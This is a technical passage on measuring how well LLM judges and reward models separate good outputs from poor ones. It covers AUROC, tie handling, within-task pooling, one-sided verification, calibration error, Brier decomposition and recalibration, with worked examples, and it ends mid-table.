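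*MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for auditing judge models, defines three rates that such an experiment should compare. The repeat flip rate measures disagreement between repeated scores of an unchanged output. The invariant flip rate is how often an edit that preserves the meaning changes the judgement by more than an allowed amount. The degradation detection rate is how often a harmful edit moves the judgement in the expected direction. A detection rate of 60% would be weak evidence of discrimination if the score also fell after 50% of harmless edits. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also compares harmless edits (paraphrases and changes of format or length) with harmful ones (rewrites that clearly break the rubric).

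When outputs get worse, the size of the change in the grader's score matters as well as its direction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model checked claims against evidence that the researchers had corrupted to different degrees, and a DeepSeek judge model scored its explanations. With misleading edits at the 70% level, Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to 16.84%, but the judge model's score fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25.

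Two things partly justify this gap. An explanation that faithfully follows misleading evidence to the wrong verdict may deserve some credit for its reasoning. The total also includes points for avoiding political and sociocultural bias, which the corruption hardly affected. Even so, a developer who looked only at the total would see a modest decline, even though the model's answers had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong.

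Human ratings of the same defects can indicate how far a grader's scores should fall. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people and language models scored 64 items with planted errors on a scale from 0 to 100. When the raters had images as well as text, people scored items with a colour error about 20 points below the baseline condition, while GPT-4o scored them 2 points above it, which was not a significant difference. For gender errors, people's scores fell by 28 points and GPT-4o's by 9.

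A grader's sensitivity can also depend on where the defect is. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) found that models' quality scores responded much less to damage in a program's code than to damage in its documentation. A test with defects in only one place could therefore overstate or understate the grader's overall sensitivity.

A developer should check the grader's score as well as whether its comments mention the defect. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares how judge models and experts grade students' mathematics, includes two cases in which the judge model named the student's key error and still gave too high a mark.

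### Four measures of separation

The table compares the good and poor outputs in the running example. Grader C's values are typical for 100 good and 100 poor outputs.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.10 | 0.80 | About 0 |
| Overlap | 0.95 | 0.55 | About 0.83 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.05 | 0.45 | About 0.1 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.82 | About 0.5 |

The difference in means is the average score of the good outputs minus that of the poor ones. It is 8.00 − 7.90 = 0.10 for A and 8.35 − 7.55 = 0.80 for B. This difference depends on the units of the scale, so researchers often divide it by the standard deviation within the groups, which gives 0.16 for A and 1.64 for B.

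Overlap is the proportion that the two conditional score distributions have in common:

overlap = Σ min[ p(s | good), p(s | poor) ]

For A, the three scores contribute 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.95 to the overlap. For B, only the score of 8 contributes, so the overlap is 0.55. If good and poor outputs are equally common, the best possible rule for guessing quality from the score has an error rate of half the overlap, which is 47.5% for A and 27.5% for B.

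The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap, across all scores, between the share of poor outputs at or below a score and the share of good outputs at or below it. For B, the gap is 0.45 − 0 = 0.45 at a score of 7 and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 at 8, so the distance is 0.45. For A, the gap is 0.05 at both scores.

For AUROC, which counts a tie as half, the pairs of one good and one poor output divide as follows:

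| Pairs out of 10,000 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Good output scores higher | 3,200 | 6,425 |
| Tie | 4,400 | 3,575 |
| Poor output scores higher | 2,400 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Because each comparison involves one good and one poor output, AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a grader gives every good output an 8, half of the poor outputs a 7, and the other half a 9. The overlap is zero because no score occurs in both groups, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.5. But the difference in means is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. Each score shows whether an output is good or poor, but higher scores do not mean better outputs, so picking the highest-scoring answer is not a reliable way to find the best one.

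Overlap is also biased downward in small sets. Grader C's scores are random, but chance differences between the two groups at each of its ten scores reduce the overlap to about 0.83, which would make C look better than A. AUROC does not have this bias, because chance is as likely to push it below 0.5 as above.

Comparing the two distributions can show which group of outputs a grader scores badly, which may not be clear from a single number. In *PRECISE*, Jina Turbo, a model built to rank search results, correctly gave low scores to irrelevant results but also gave 0.4 or less to many relevant ones. Its errors were therefore almost entirely in the scores of relevant results.

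### The ROC curve

A developer can turn scores into decisions by setting a pass mark. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for each possible pass mark, the share of good outputs that pass on the vertical axis against the share of poor outputs that pass on the horizontal axis.

| Pass mark | A, good passed | A, poor passed | B, good passed | B, poor passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
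| 9 | 20% | 15% | 35% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 75% | 100% | 55% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curve starts at the bottom left, where no outputs pass, and ends at the top right, where all of them do. If a grader can't tell good outputs from poor ones, its curve follows the diagonal. A perfect grader's curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top. A's curve stays close to the diagonal. B's curve rises to 35% of good outputs before any poor ones pass, then continues in a straight line to the point where 100% of good outputs and 55% of poor ones pass.

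AUROC is the area under this curve. For B, the sloping part contributes 0.55 × (0.35 + 1) / 2 = 0.37 and the flat part 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, for a total of 0.82. The straight line across the tied eights counts each tie as one half. When scores rise with quality, as they do for A and B, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the greatest height of the curve above the diagonal.

Long straight segments in the curve mean that many outputs share a score. In the study by Amin and colleagues, Gemini gave 181 of 517 submissions a score of 1.00, so its curve starts with a straight line from the origin to the point where about 70% of the accepted submissions and 20% of the others pass. No pass mark can separate those 181 submissions, even though roughly 70 of them had failed.

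### Uncertainty in small sets

A set of 200 outputs gives only an estimate of a grader's AUROC. DeLong's method, a standard way to calculate an interval, starts from individual outputs. For each good output, find the share of poor outputs that it outscores, counting ties as half. For each poor output, find the share of good outputs that outscore it, again counting ties as half. Both lists have the AUROC as their average. With m good and n poor outputs, the standard error is:

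SE = √( V(good) / m + V(poor) / n )

where V(good) and V(poor) are the sample variances of the two lists. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

For Grader B, each good output that scored 8 outscores the 45 poor outputs that scored 7 and ties with the 55 that scored 8, so its share is 0.725. Each good output that scored 9 has a share of 1. Poor outputs that scored 7 have a share of 1, and those that scored 8 have a share of 0.675. The table shows the resulting intervals and those for a smaller set with the same proportions.

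| Set | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good and 100 poor | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| 20 good and 20 poor | 0.38 to 0.70 | 0.73 to 0.91 |

Even with 200 outputs, A's interval includes 0.5, so the data are consistent with A not separating good outputs from poor ones. With only 40 outputs, the developer also could not rule out that A is fairly useful.

The method fails when every good output scores higher than every poor one. All the shares are then 1, so both variances are zero and the interval has no width, however few outputs there are. With three good and three poor outputs, a grader that assigns random scores without ties has a 1 in 20 chance of separating them perfectly.

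The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. Amin and colleagues had 517 submissions from 184 combinations of one participant and one problem, and successive attempts at a problem resemble each other. They therefore used a clustered bootstrap. They drew whole combinations at random with replacement, recalculated the AUROC, repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing single submissions would have treated similar attempts as independent and probably made the intervals too narrow.

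### How the treatment of ties changes the result

Instead of AUROC, many studies report how often the better output gets the higher score. The result depends heavily on whether ties count as wrong (strict agreement) or right (lenient agreement). The table applies each rule to the running example and to a grader that always gives the same score, with expected values for C.

| Rule for ties | A | B | C | Always the same score |
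|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (strict) | 32% | 64% | 45% | 0% |
| Half right | 54% | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| Right (lenient) | 76% | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Left out | 57% | 100% | 50% | Undefined |

A ranks below random scores (C) under strict agreement and far above them under lenient agreement. Neither comparison is fair, because A often gives tied scores and C seldom does. If ties count as half, every grader that can't tell good outputs from poor ones gets 50%. Leaving ties out hides how often a grader gave both outputs the same score, which is why B appears perfect under that rule.

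Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, used strict and lenient agreement to evaluate 12 judge models. Each model scored the chosen and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts, rating every answer ten times on a 1–5 scale and on a 1–10 scale. Each model was given one answer at a time, without a reference answer.

On the longer scale, chosen answers often averaged above 8, and rejected answers averaged only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically as a judge, gave rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that judge models score generously by default because most answers look strong in isolation.

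The high averages alone don't prove this, since a rejected answer may still be decent. Agreement with the preferences is stronger evidence. On the scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the chosen answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs (strict agreement) and at least an equal score in 92.6% (lenient agreement). It gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs and scored the rejected answer higher in only 7.4%. The last two columns below are calculated from the strict and lenient figures.

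| Judge model and scale | Strict | Lenient | Ties | Ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4 14B, 1 to 5 | 29.4% | 91.6% | 62.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 8B, 1 to 5 | 32.5% | 75.3% | 42.8% | 53.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% | 51.2% |

Llama 8B does better than Phi-4 under the strict rule, but much worse under the lenient one and clearly worse when ties count as half. Strict agreement can be a misleading sign of progress. InternLM2.5's strict agreement doubled on the longer scale, but its reversals more than doubled, from 14.1% to 31.9%. The model gave different scores to more pairs without getting any better at identifying which answer was preferred.

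Girrbach and colleagues point out that breaking ties at random raises accuracy. A judge model that is right in 40% of pairs, wrong in 10% and tied in 50% reaches 65%. This is the same as counting each tie as half correct, so it is a fair way to compare judge models, but it hides the fact that half of the choices were random. Reporting the tie rate next to the accuracy avoids this problem.

These percentages measure agreement with GPT-4, whose preferences served as the gold labels, so some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. The same group then tested scores taken from the judge models' internal probabilities and activations, which produce fewer ties.

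### Discrimination within a task and across tasks

Girrbach and colleagues compared two answers to the same prompt. Many other tests pool answers to all tasks and calculate one AUROC, which can make a grader look much better than it is. Suppose an AI model gives 100 answers to an easy question, 90 of them correct, and 100 to a hard one, 10 of them correct. A grader scores every answer to the easy question 9 and every answer to the hard question 6. Within each question, every correct answer ties with every incorrect one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

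The pooled figure also includes pairs from different questions. In 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs, a correct answer to the easy question outscores an incorrect answer to the hard one. In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, an incorrect answer to the easy question outscores a correct answer to the hard one. The remaining 1,800 pairs come from the same question and contribute 900, so the pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. The grader's scores separate easy questions from hard ones but cannot help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

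Pooling scores across questions can also hide a grader's ability to discriminate. If correct answers score 9 and incorrect ones 8 on one question, and 6 and 5 on another, the grader separates them perfectly within each question. With equal numbers in all four groups, its pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because correct answers to the second question score below incorrect answers to the first.

To measure discrimination within tasks, a developer counts only pairs from the same task. Tasks whose answers are all good or all poor contribute no pairs. The developer also has to choose between weighting every pair equally, which lets tasks with many answers dominate the result, and weighting every task equally.

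Testing a grader only on hard problems removes part of the advantage it gets from recognising easy ones. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, screened nine reward models on GPQA questions that a Llama model answered correctly less than 20% of the time. Their AUROCs for separating correct from incorrect answers were between 0.44 and 0.52, about what random scores would achieve. On similarly hard problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH500, a Qwen reward model that scores the steps of a solution reached 0.76, but the next best model reached only 0.60. A developer who needs a reward model mainly for hard problems would therefore learn little from a high average over a whole benchmark.

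An average over tasks can also hide a grader's complete failure on some of them. Yin and colleagues asked 19 AI models to write a separate verifier program for each of their 222 remaining tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 solutions of known validity. On average, the verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. The 67.4% average could mean that a typical verifier missed about a third of the valid solutions to its task, or that some verifiers rejected every valid solution while others accepted nearly all of them.

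The false rejections were highly concentrated in a minority of verifiers. In separate sets of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected every solution to their task, and these verifiers caused 93.3 to 95.5% of all false rejections. Records for nine models showed a similar share, from 87.9 to 96.0%. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers therefore could not tell valid solutions from invalid ones on about a third of the tasks, and they rejected few valid solutions on the others.

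One such verifier checked a task in which a customer wanted to close a credit card. The model had written a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the verifier rejected them. It also rejected every invalid solution, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only invalid solutions.

Yin and colleagues' main measure adds the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected and subtracts 100. A verifier that rejects every solution to its task scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, as does one that accepts everything. A list of results by task shows whether failures are spread out or concentrated in a few tasks, which the average doesn't show.

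### When hardly any good outputs may be lost

AUROC averages over all pass marks, including many that nobody would use. For example, two made-up graders both have an AUROC of 0.90. The first gives all poor outputs a 7, 90% of good outputs a 9 and the other 10% a 5. The second gives all good outputs a 9, 80% of poor outputs a 7 and the other 20% a 9. If a developer is willing to lose at most 5% of good outputs, the first grader can't reject any poor outputs, because any pass mark above 7 also rejects 10% of the good ones. The second can reject 80% of the poor outputs without losing any good ones.

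A and B differ more under the same limit than they do in AUROC. With a pass mark of 8, B rejects 45% of poor outputs and no good ones. A would reject 20% of good outputs at that pass mark, which is over the limit, so its pass mark has to be low enough to accept every output.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study this situation in mathematics, where valid proofs of hard problems are rare and experts have little time to check candidates. One-sided verification sets a limit τ on the loss of valid proofs and then asks for the largest possible reduction in invalid ones:

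maximise P(reject | invalid) subject to P(reject | valid) ≤ τ

One of Nie and colleagues' test sets, Putnam100, has 50 valid and 58 invalid proofs for problems from the Putnam competition for university students. They compared three methods. A single judgement is one pass-or-reject verdict on the whole proof. Voting collects 16 such verdicts and rejects the proof if the number of rejections reaches a threshold. OSVERIFY, their own method, goes through the proof in progressively smaller pieces, lists possible errors, and then judges each one 16 times. The proof's score is the largest number of votes any one error receives for being serious enough to invalidate the proof.

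The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected when it could lose at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | 0% | 0% |
| Voting | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| OSVERIFY | 70.4% | 82.9% |

The zeros arose because single judgements rejected more than 5% of valid proofs on average. A single verdict has no threshold to adjust, so the only way to stay within the limit was to pass every proof. Single judgements could still contain information. With a limit of 10%, those by GPT-5 mini qualified and rejected 63.1% of invalid proofs, although those by GPT-OSS-120B still failed to qualify.

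More votes did not close the gap between voting and OSVERIFY. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes by GPT-OSS-120B from 16 to 64, the share of invalid proofs rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7%. More votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a proof, but they don't help if the model rejects some valid proofs as often as invalid ones. Training the part of OSVERIFY that judges possible errors raised its result with GPT-OSS-120B from 70.4% to 89.6%.

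The results in the table are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same proofs that they used for the test. With 50 valid proofs, a 5% limit allows a method to wrongly reject only two, so one unusual proof can move the threshold. In a more realistic test with GPT-OSS-120B, they set the threshold on 100 other valid proofs. Voting then rejected none of the 58 invalid proofs, since even 16 rejections out of 16 did not meet the stricter requirement. OSVERIFY rejected 45 of them (77.6%) and wrongly rejected two valid proofs.

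Differences in style might also help or hurt a verifier on Putnam100, because the valid proofs are official solutions and language models wrote the invalid ones. Hard2Verify, another of the test sets, avoids this problem because language models wrote all of its solutions. At the 5% limit, OSVERIFY with GPT-OSS-120B rejected 84.7% of invalid solutions there, compared with 69.2% for voting. With GPT-5 mini, the gap was much smaller, at 85.7% against 82.9%.

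The share of invalid proofs rejected determines how much work remains for the experts. If p is the share of valid proofs among all candidates, the number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one they receive is:

1 + [ (1 − p) × P(pass | invalid) ] / [ p × P(pass | valid) ]

Suppose one in 20 candidate proofs is valid. Without a verifier, experts read 20 proofs for each valid one. If filtering loses 5% of the valid proofs, they would read about 13 after voting and about 7 after OSVERIFY, based on the GPT-OSS-120B results in the table.

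In other uses, the limit is on how many poor outputs pass. Bae set thresholds so that reward models would accept 1% of incorrect answers to hard problems. At that setting, the models accepted only 2 to 15% of correct answers. The Qwen reward model reached the 15% on MATH500, and its AUROC was 0.76 on a slightly harder selection of problems. When Bae raised the limit to 5% of incorrect answers, the same model accepted 54% of correct ones.

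## Calibration tests taken from weather forecasting and classifier evaluation

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show how likely an output scored 8 is to be good. Weather forecasters have long had to check this kind of thing for their own forecasts. Their tests, and later versions for classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), also work for graders once each score represents a probability. A grader that cannot tell good outputs from poor ones can still get a perfect result on the best-known of these tests, expected calibration error.

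### Turning a score into a probability

A simple way to convert a score from 1 to 10 into a probability is to divide it by 10, so that 8 becomes 0.8. Few rubrics justify this. An 8 from a judge model may mean "good, with small flaws", not that four in five such outputs are good. Dividing by 10 also never gives less than 0.1, while the equally simple formula (s − 1) / 9, where s is the score, runs from 0 to 1 and turns an 8 into 0.78. A calibration test therefore checks the conversion as well as the grader.

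A developer can avoid having to convert scores to probabilities by asking the judge model for a probability, averaging repeated yes/no verdicts, or using the model's internal probability for the word "yes". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model's internal probabilities and its stated confidence are not interchangeable, because one can be well calibrated while the other is not. With enough gold labels, the developer can instead learn the conversion from data, which is called recalibration.

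### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram takes five steps:

1. Convert every score to a probability.
2. Put outputs with the same or similar probabilities into groups, called bins.
3. For each bin, calculate the average probability and the share of outputs that are good.
4. Plot the share of good outputs on the vertical axis against the average probability on the horizontal axis, and draw the diagonal where the two are equal.
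5. Add a histogram of the number of outputs in each bin, because a point based on five outputs means little.

Points below the diagonal show that the scores are too high, and points above it show that they are too low. Graders A and B use only three scores, so each score can have its own bin:

| Score divided by 10 | Outputs | Share good, A | Share good, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45 | 44% | 0% |
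| 0.8 | 120 | 50% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 35 | 57% | 100% |

A's points lie on a shallow line well below the diagonal. B's line is steep and crosses the diagonal between 0.8 and 0.9. Distance from the diagonal shows miscalibration, and steepness shows discrimination. A grader whose scores were unrelated to quality would produce a flat line.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs:

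ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × | share good − average probability |

The ECE for A is 0.225 × 0.256 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.175 × 0.329 = 0.295. For B, it is 0.225 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.258 + 0.175 × 0.1 = 0.330. Grader C, whose scores are random, typically has an ECE of about 0.26. Since a lower ECE is better, ranking the three graders by ECE reverses their correct order.

A and B both have an average probability of 0.795, but only half of the outputs are good. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between 0.795 and 0.5, which is 0.295. A has this minimum ECE because all its scores are too high. B's sevens and eights are also too high, but its nines are too low, because a 9 implies that 90% of the outputs are good and all of them were. Errors in opposite directions add up in ECE instead of cancelling, so B's nines raise its ECE above the minimum.

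A grader that gave 0.5 to all 200 outputs would have an ECE of zero. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, notes that a model can reach zero by ignoring its input and always giving the overall frequency.

### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

With p for the probability and y for the outcome (1 or 0), the formula for the Brier score is:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the output is good and 0.64 if it is poor. Lower scores are better, and a grader scores 0 only if it gives every good output a probability of 1 and every poor output a probability of 0. A scores 0.336 and B scores 0.301, so B does better on this measure.

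To see how the Brier score rewards discrimination, take all the outputs with the same probability p and let q be the share of them that are good. Their average squared error is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only if p equals q, so a grader gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true frequency. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and ECE is not one. The second term is small if q is close to 0 or 1, which happens when good and poor outputs receive different scores.

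In 1973 Allan Murphy used this to split the Brier score into three parts. With w for a bin's share of the outputs and b for the base rate, they are:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ w (p − q)²

resolution = Σ w (q − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a high value is bad, while a high resolution is good. Uncertainty depends only on the set of outputs, so it is the same for every grader. The formula follows from averaging the two terms above over all bins. The average of q(1 − q) is the variation in quality within bins, which equals the total variation, b(1 − b), minus the variation between bins (the resolution).

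For B, the resolution is 0.225 × (0 − 0.5)² + 0.6 × (0.542 − 0.5)² + 0.175 × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.101. The table shows all the parts:

| | ECE | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.295 | 0.336 | 0.0876 | 0.0016 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.330 | 0.301 | 0.1520 | 0.1010 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Resolution can't exceed uncertainty. Grader B's resolution is 40% of that maximum, and grader A's is less than 1%. The other conversion, (s − 1) / 9, would change both graders' ECE, Brier score and reliability but not their resolution, because the same outputs would still be binned together.

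The Brier score alone can also mislead as a test of discrimination, since a constant score of 0.5 beats both graders. B's scores are so inflated that its reliability term is larger than its resolution term. The developer can correct this by replacing each score with the observed share of good outputs at that score: 0 for a 7, 0.54 for an 8 and 1 for a 9. The reliability term then falls to zero, and B's Brier score falls to 0.25 − 0.101 = 0.149. The same correction lowers A's Brier score only to 0.248, barely better than the constant's 0.25.

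ECE can hide differences of this kind in real systems too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals of a model's confidence in its answers. Their ECEs lay between 0.036 and 0.043, and the difference between best and worst was well within the margin of error. Yet the signal based on the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of the confidence the model stated in words. The signals covered partly different questions, which may account for some of the difference in resolution.

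ECE and the Brier score can also rank the same two predictors differently. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compares two formulas that predict a judge model's own yes/no answers about search results. One is a simple logistic regression, and the other is a psychometric model that estimates how difficult each check is and how well it separates good results from poor ones. On one collection of searches, the logistic regression had the lower ECE (0.007 against 0.017), but the psychometric model had the lower Brier score on 97.8% of the searches.

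The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, is −log p for a good output and −log(1 − p) for a poor one. It is also a proper scoring rule, but its average becomes infinite if the grader gives even one poor output a probability of 1. That would have happened to Gemini in the programming contest, where it gave about 70 failed submissions a score of 1.00.

### Isotonic regression instead of hand-chosen bins

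Graders that output decimals seldom give two outputs exactly the same score, so the evaluator has to group scores into bins. The choice of bins can change the result even for Grader B. With five bins of equal width, 0.8 falls on the border between two bins. B's ECE is 0.330 if 0.8 goes into the lower one. Putting it in the upper one groups the scores of 0.8 and 0.9, so their errors partly cancel and the ECE falls to 0.295, the same as A's.

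*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives an example using real forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, on 86 days in 2016. For one forecasting method, reliability diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different. The paper's method, CORP, lets the data determine the bins. It assumes only that a higher score should not mean a lower chance of a good output, and it uses isotonic regression to find the best-fitting curve that never falls.

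The calculation, known as the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, starts by sorting the outputs by score and finding the share of good ones at each score. Wherever the share falls as the score rises, the algorithm merges the two neighbouring groups and uses their joint share. It repeats this until no falls remain. Suppose there are ten outputs at each of the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, of which 1, 5, 3 and 9 are good. The share falls from 50% to 30% between 0.4 and 0.6, so the algorithm merges those groups into one with 8 good outputs out of 20, or 40%. The shares are now 10%, 40%, 40% and 90%, which never fall, so the algorithm stops.

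The flat parts of the curve are the bins. In the Niamey data, a European forecasting system calculated the chance of rain from 52 simulations. The algorithm gave all forecasts between 9/52 and 20/52 a value of 0.125, and all those between 21/52 and 42/52 a value of 0.481. Within each range, how often it rained did not detectably vary with the forecast. For a grader, a long flat part would show that differences between scores in that range don't indicate differences in quality.

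CORP also has its own version of Murphy's decomposition. It compares the average scores of the original probabilities, the values after isotonic regression, and a constant equal to the base rate.

miscalibration = original − after isotonic regression

discrimination = constant − after isotonic regression

original = miscalibration − discrimination + constant

These definitions work with any proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or the logarithmic score, and neither term can be negative. If the share of good outputs never falls as the score rises, the terms for the Brier score equal Murphy's reliability and resolution, as they do for A and B.

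The two decompositions differ for a grader whose scores are reversed. A reversed version of B, which gives sevens to good outputs and nines to poor ones, has the same resolution as B, 0.101. But isotonic regression merges all its scores into a single group at 0.5, so its discrimination term is zero. The discrimination term is therefore more useful to anyone who plans to pick the highest-scoring outputs.

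The European forecasts for Niamey had the same problem as Grader B. Their discrimination term was higher than that of a simple forecast based on past climate (0.044 against 0.032), but so was their miscalibration (0.066 against 0.022). This gave them a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the climate forecast's 0.234 and the 0.244 that a constant forecast would have scored.

Dimitriadis and colleagues add a consistency band to show which departures from the diagonal could be due to chance. They assume that the probabilities are correct, simulate outcomes many times and mark the range that contains 90% of the results. If a 9 meant a 90% chance of being good, the band for the 35 nines would run from 28 to 34 good outputs. B's 35 is just above this band, and A's 20 is far below it. Like DeLong's method, this one assumes that the outputs are independent.

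### Murphy, reliability and ROC curves side by side

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses three plots to display a set of forecasts. The reliability diagram shows only calibration, the ROC curve shows only discrimination, and the Murphy curve shows the loss that would result from decisions based on the probabilities.

Suppose the penalty is θ for passing a poor output and 1 − θ for failing a good one, where θ is between 0 and 1. A user who trusts the grader should pass every output whose predicted probability of being good is above θ. The Murphy curve shows twice the average penalty under this rule for each θ. Its height at θ = 0.5, where the two penalties are equal, is the share of wrong decisions. The area under the curve is the Brier score. If one grader's curve is below another's at every θ, that grader is the better choice whatever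 the penalties.

With scores divided by 10, the curves for A and B are identical for θ below 0.7, where both graders pass everything, and above 0.9, where both fail everything. Between those values, B's curve is lower. At θ = 0.75, where passing a poor output is penalized three times as heavily as failing a good one, A's curve is at 0.61 and B's is at 0.41. The constant 0.5 is at 0.25 there, because the user then fails every output. Replacing B's scores with the observed frequencies lowers its height there to 0.16 and brings its whole curve below the constant's. B's scores therefore contained useful information, but dividing them by 10 led to bad decisions.

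Next-day solar flare forecasts show why one plot is not enough. The constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.211 on this set.

| Source of the forecast | Brier | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weather and ocean agency | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

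The American forecast is the best in every respect. The Korean forecast has a better Brier score than the Dublin forecast, but only because its probabilities are better calibrated. If both were recalibrated on these data, the Dublin score would fall to 0.159 and the Korean score to 0.176. Their Murphy curves cross even without recalibration, with the Dublin forecast better for values of θ up to about 0.3 and the Korean forecast better for values above 0.5.

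### Why recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged

Recalibration replaces each raw score with a new value, using a rule that the developer fits to labelled outputs. Three rules are common. Isotonic regression assigns the values from the CORP diagram. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling first convert the probability to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back at the end:

temperature scaling: new log odds = old log odds / T

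Platt scaling: new log odds = a × old log odds + b

A temperature T above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5. For *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model trained to compare answers with a reference, a temperature of 1.75 gave nearly perfect calibration. At that temperature, 0.9 becomes 0.78. Temperature scaling leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can't move a probability across 0.5. It therefore can't repair Grader B, whose sevens start at 0.7 and should be at 0. Platt scaling can move them below 0.5 because it adds a constant b.

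None of these rules can make a grader better at ranking outputs. A strictly increasing rule always maps a higher raw score to a higher new value, so it preserves the order of every pair of one good and one poor output, including ties. AUROC depends only on how many of these pairs have the good output ahead, the poor output ahead, or a tie, so it doesn't change.

Isotonic regression gives merged groups the same value, so it is not strictly increasing. The resulting ties can change AUROC slightly, but the method never puts one output above another that had a higher raw score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that recalibration can remove miscalibration but can't restore information that the score has already lost. To recover that information, the developer has to change the grader.

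A low ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence of a good grader. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), a paper on how well models recognise which questions they can answer, found that temperature scaling gave competitive ECEs while AUROC remained poor. The fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10. At a temperature of 10, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.61, so all answers end up with similar confidences close to the model's overall accuracy.

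The proof covers only single outputs, so recalibration can still change the order of models' average scores. Suppose Grader B gives one AI model all eights and another 48% sevens and 52% nines. The second model has the higher raw average, 8.04 against 8.00, but after recalibration it averages 0.52 and the first model averages 0.54. The order changes because raw averages treat the steps from 7 to 8 and from 8 to 9 as equal, while recalibration gives each step its observed value.

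A recalibration rule that uses more than the score can also change the ranking. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recalibrated a small judge model's scores to predict those of GPT-5, which served as the gold labels, and then used the results to rank five versions of an AI system. When they recalibrated using the score alone, they ordered 91.8% of pairs correctly. Adding response length to the rule raised this to 94.4%, probably because it corrected for the judge model's preference for long responses.

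### An audit of recalibration across tasks

Developers often recalibrate a grader on a task with plenty of labels and then use it on another task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this practice with eight small open judge models in eight domains, including mathematics, programming, summaries and yes/no questions. A small Qwen model answered 40 questions in each domain. Each judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the gold labels came mostly from automatic checks.

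Afrin and Shihab fitted a recalibration rule to 24 labelled answers from a source domain and tested it on 24 other answers from a target domain, using each domain in both roles. Eight judge models and 56 ordered pairs of domains gave 448 transfers. For comparison, they also fitted rules to 16 labelled answers from the target domain itself. The table shows the average change in the Brier score and how often the score got worse.

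| Rule | Source of the labels | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
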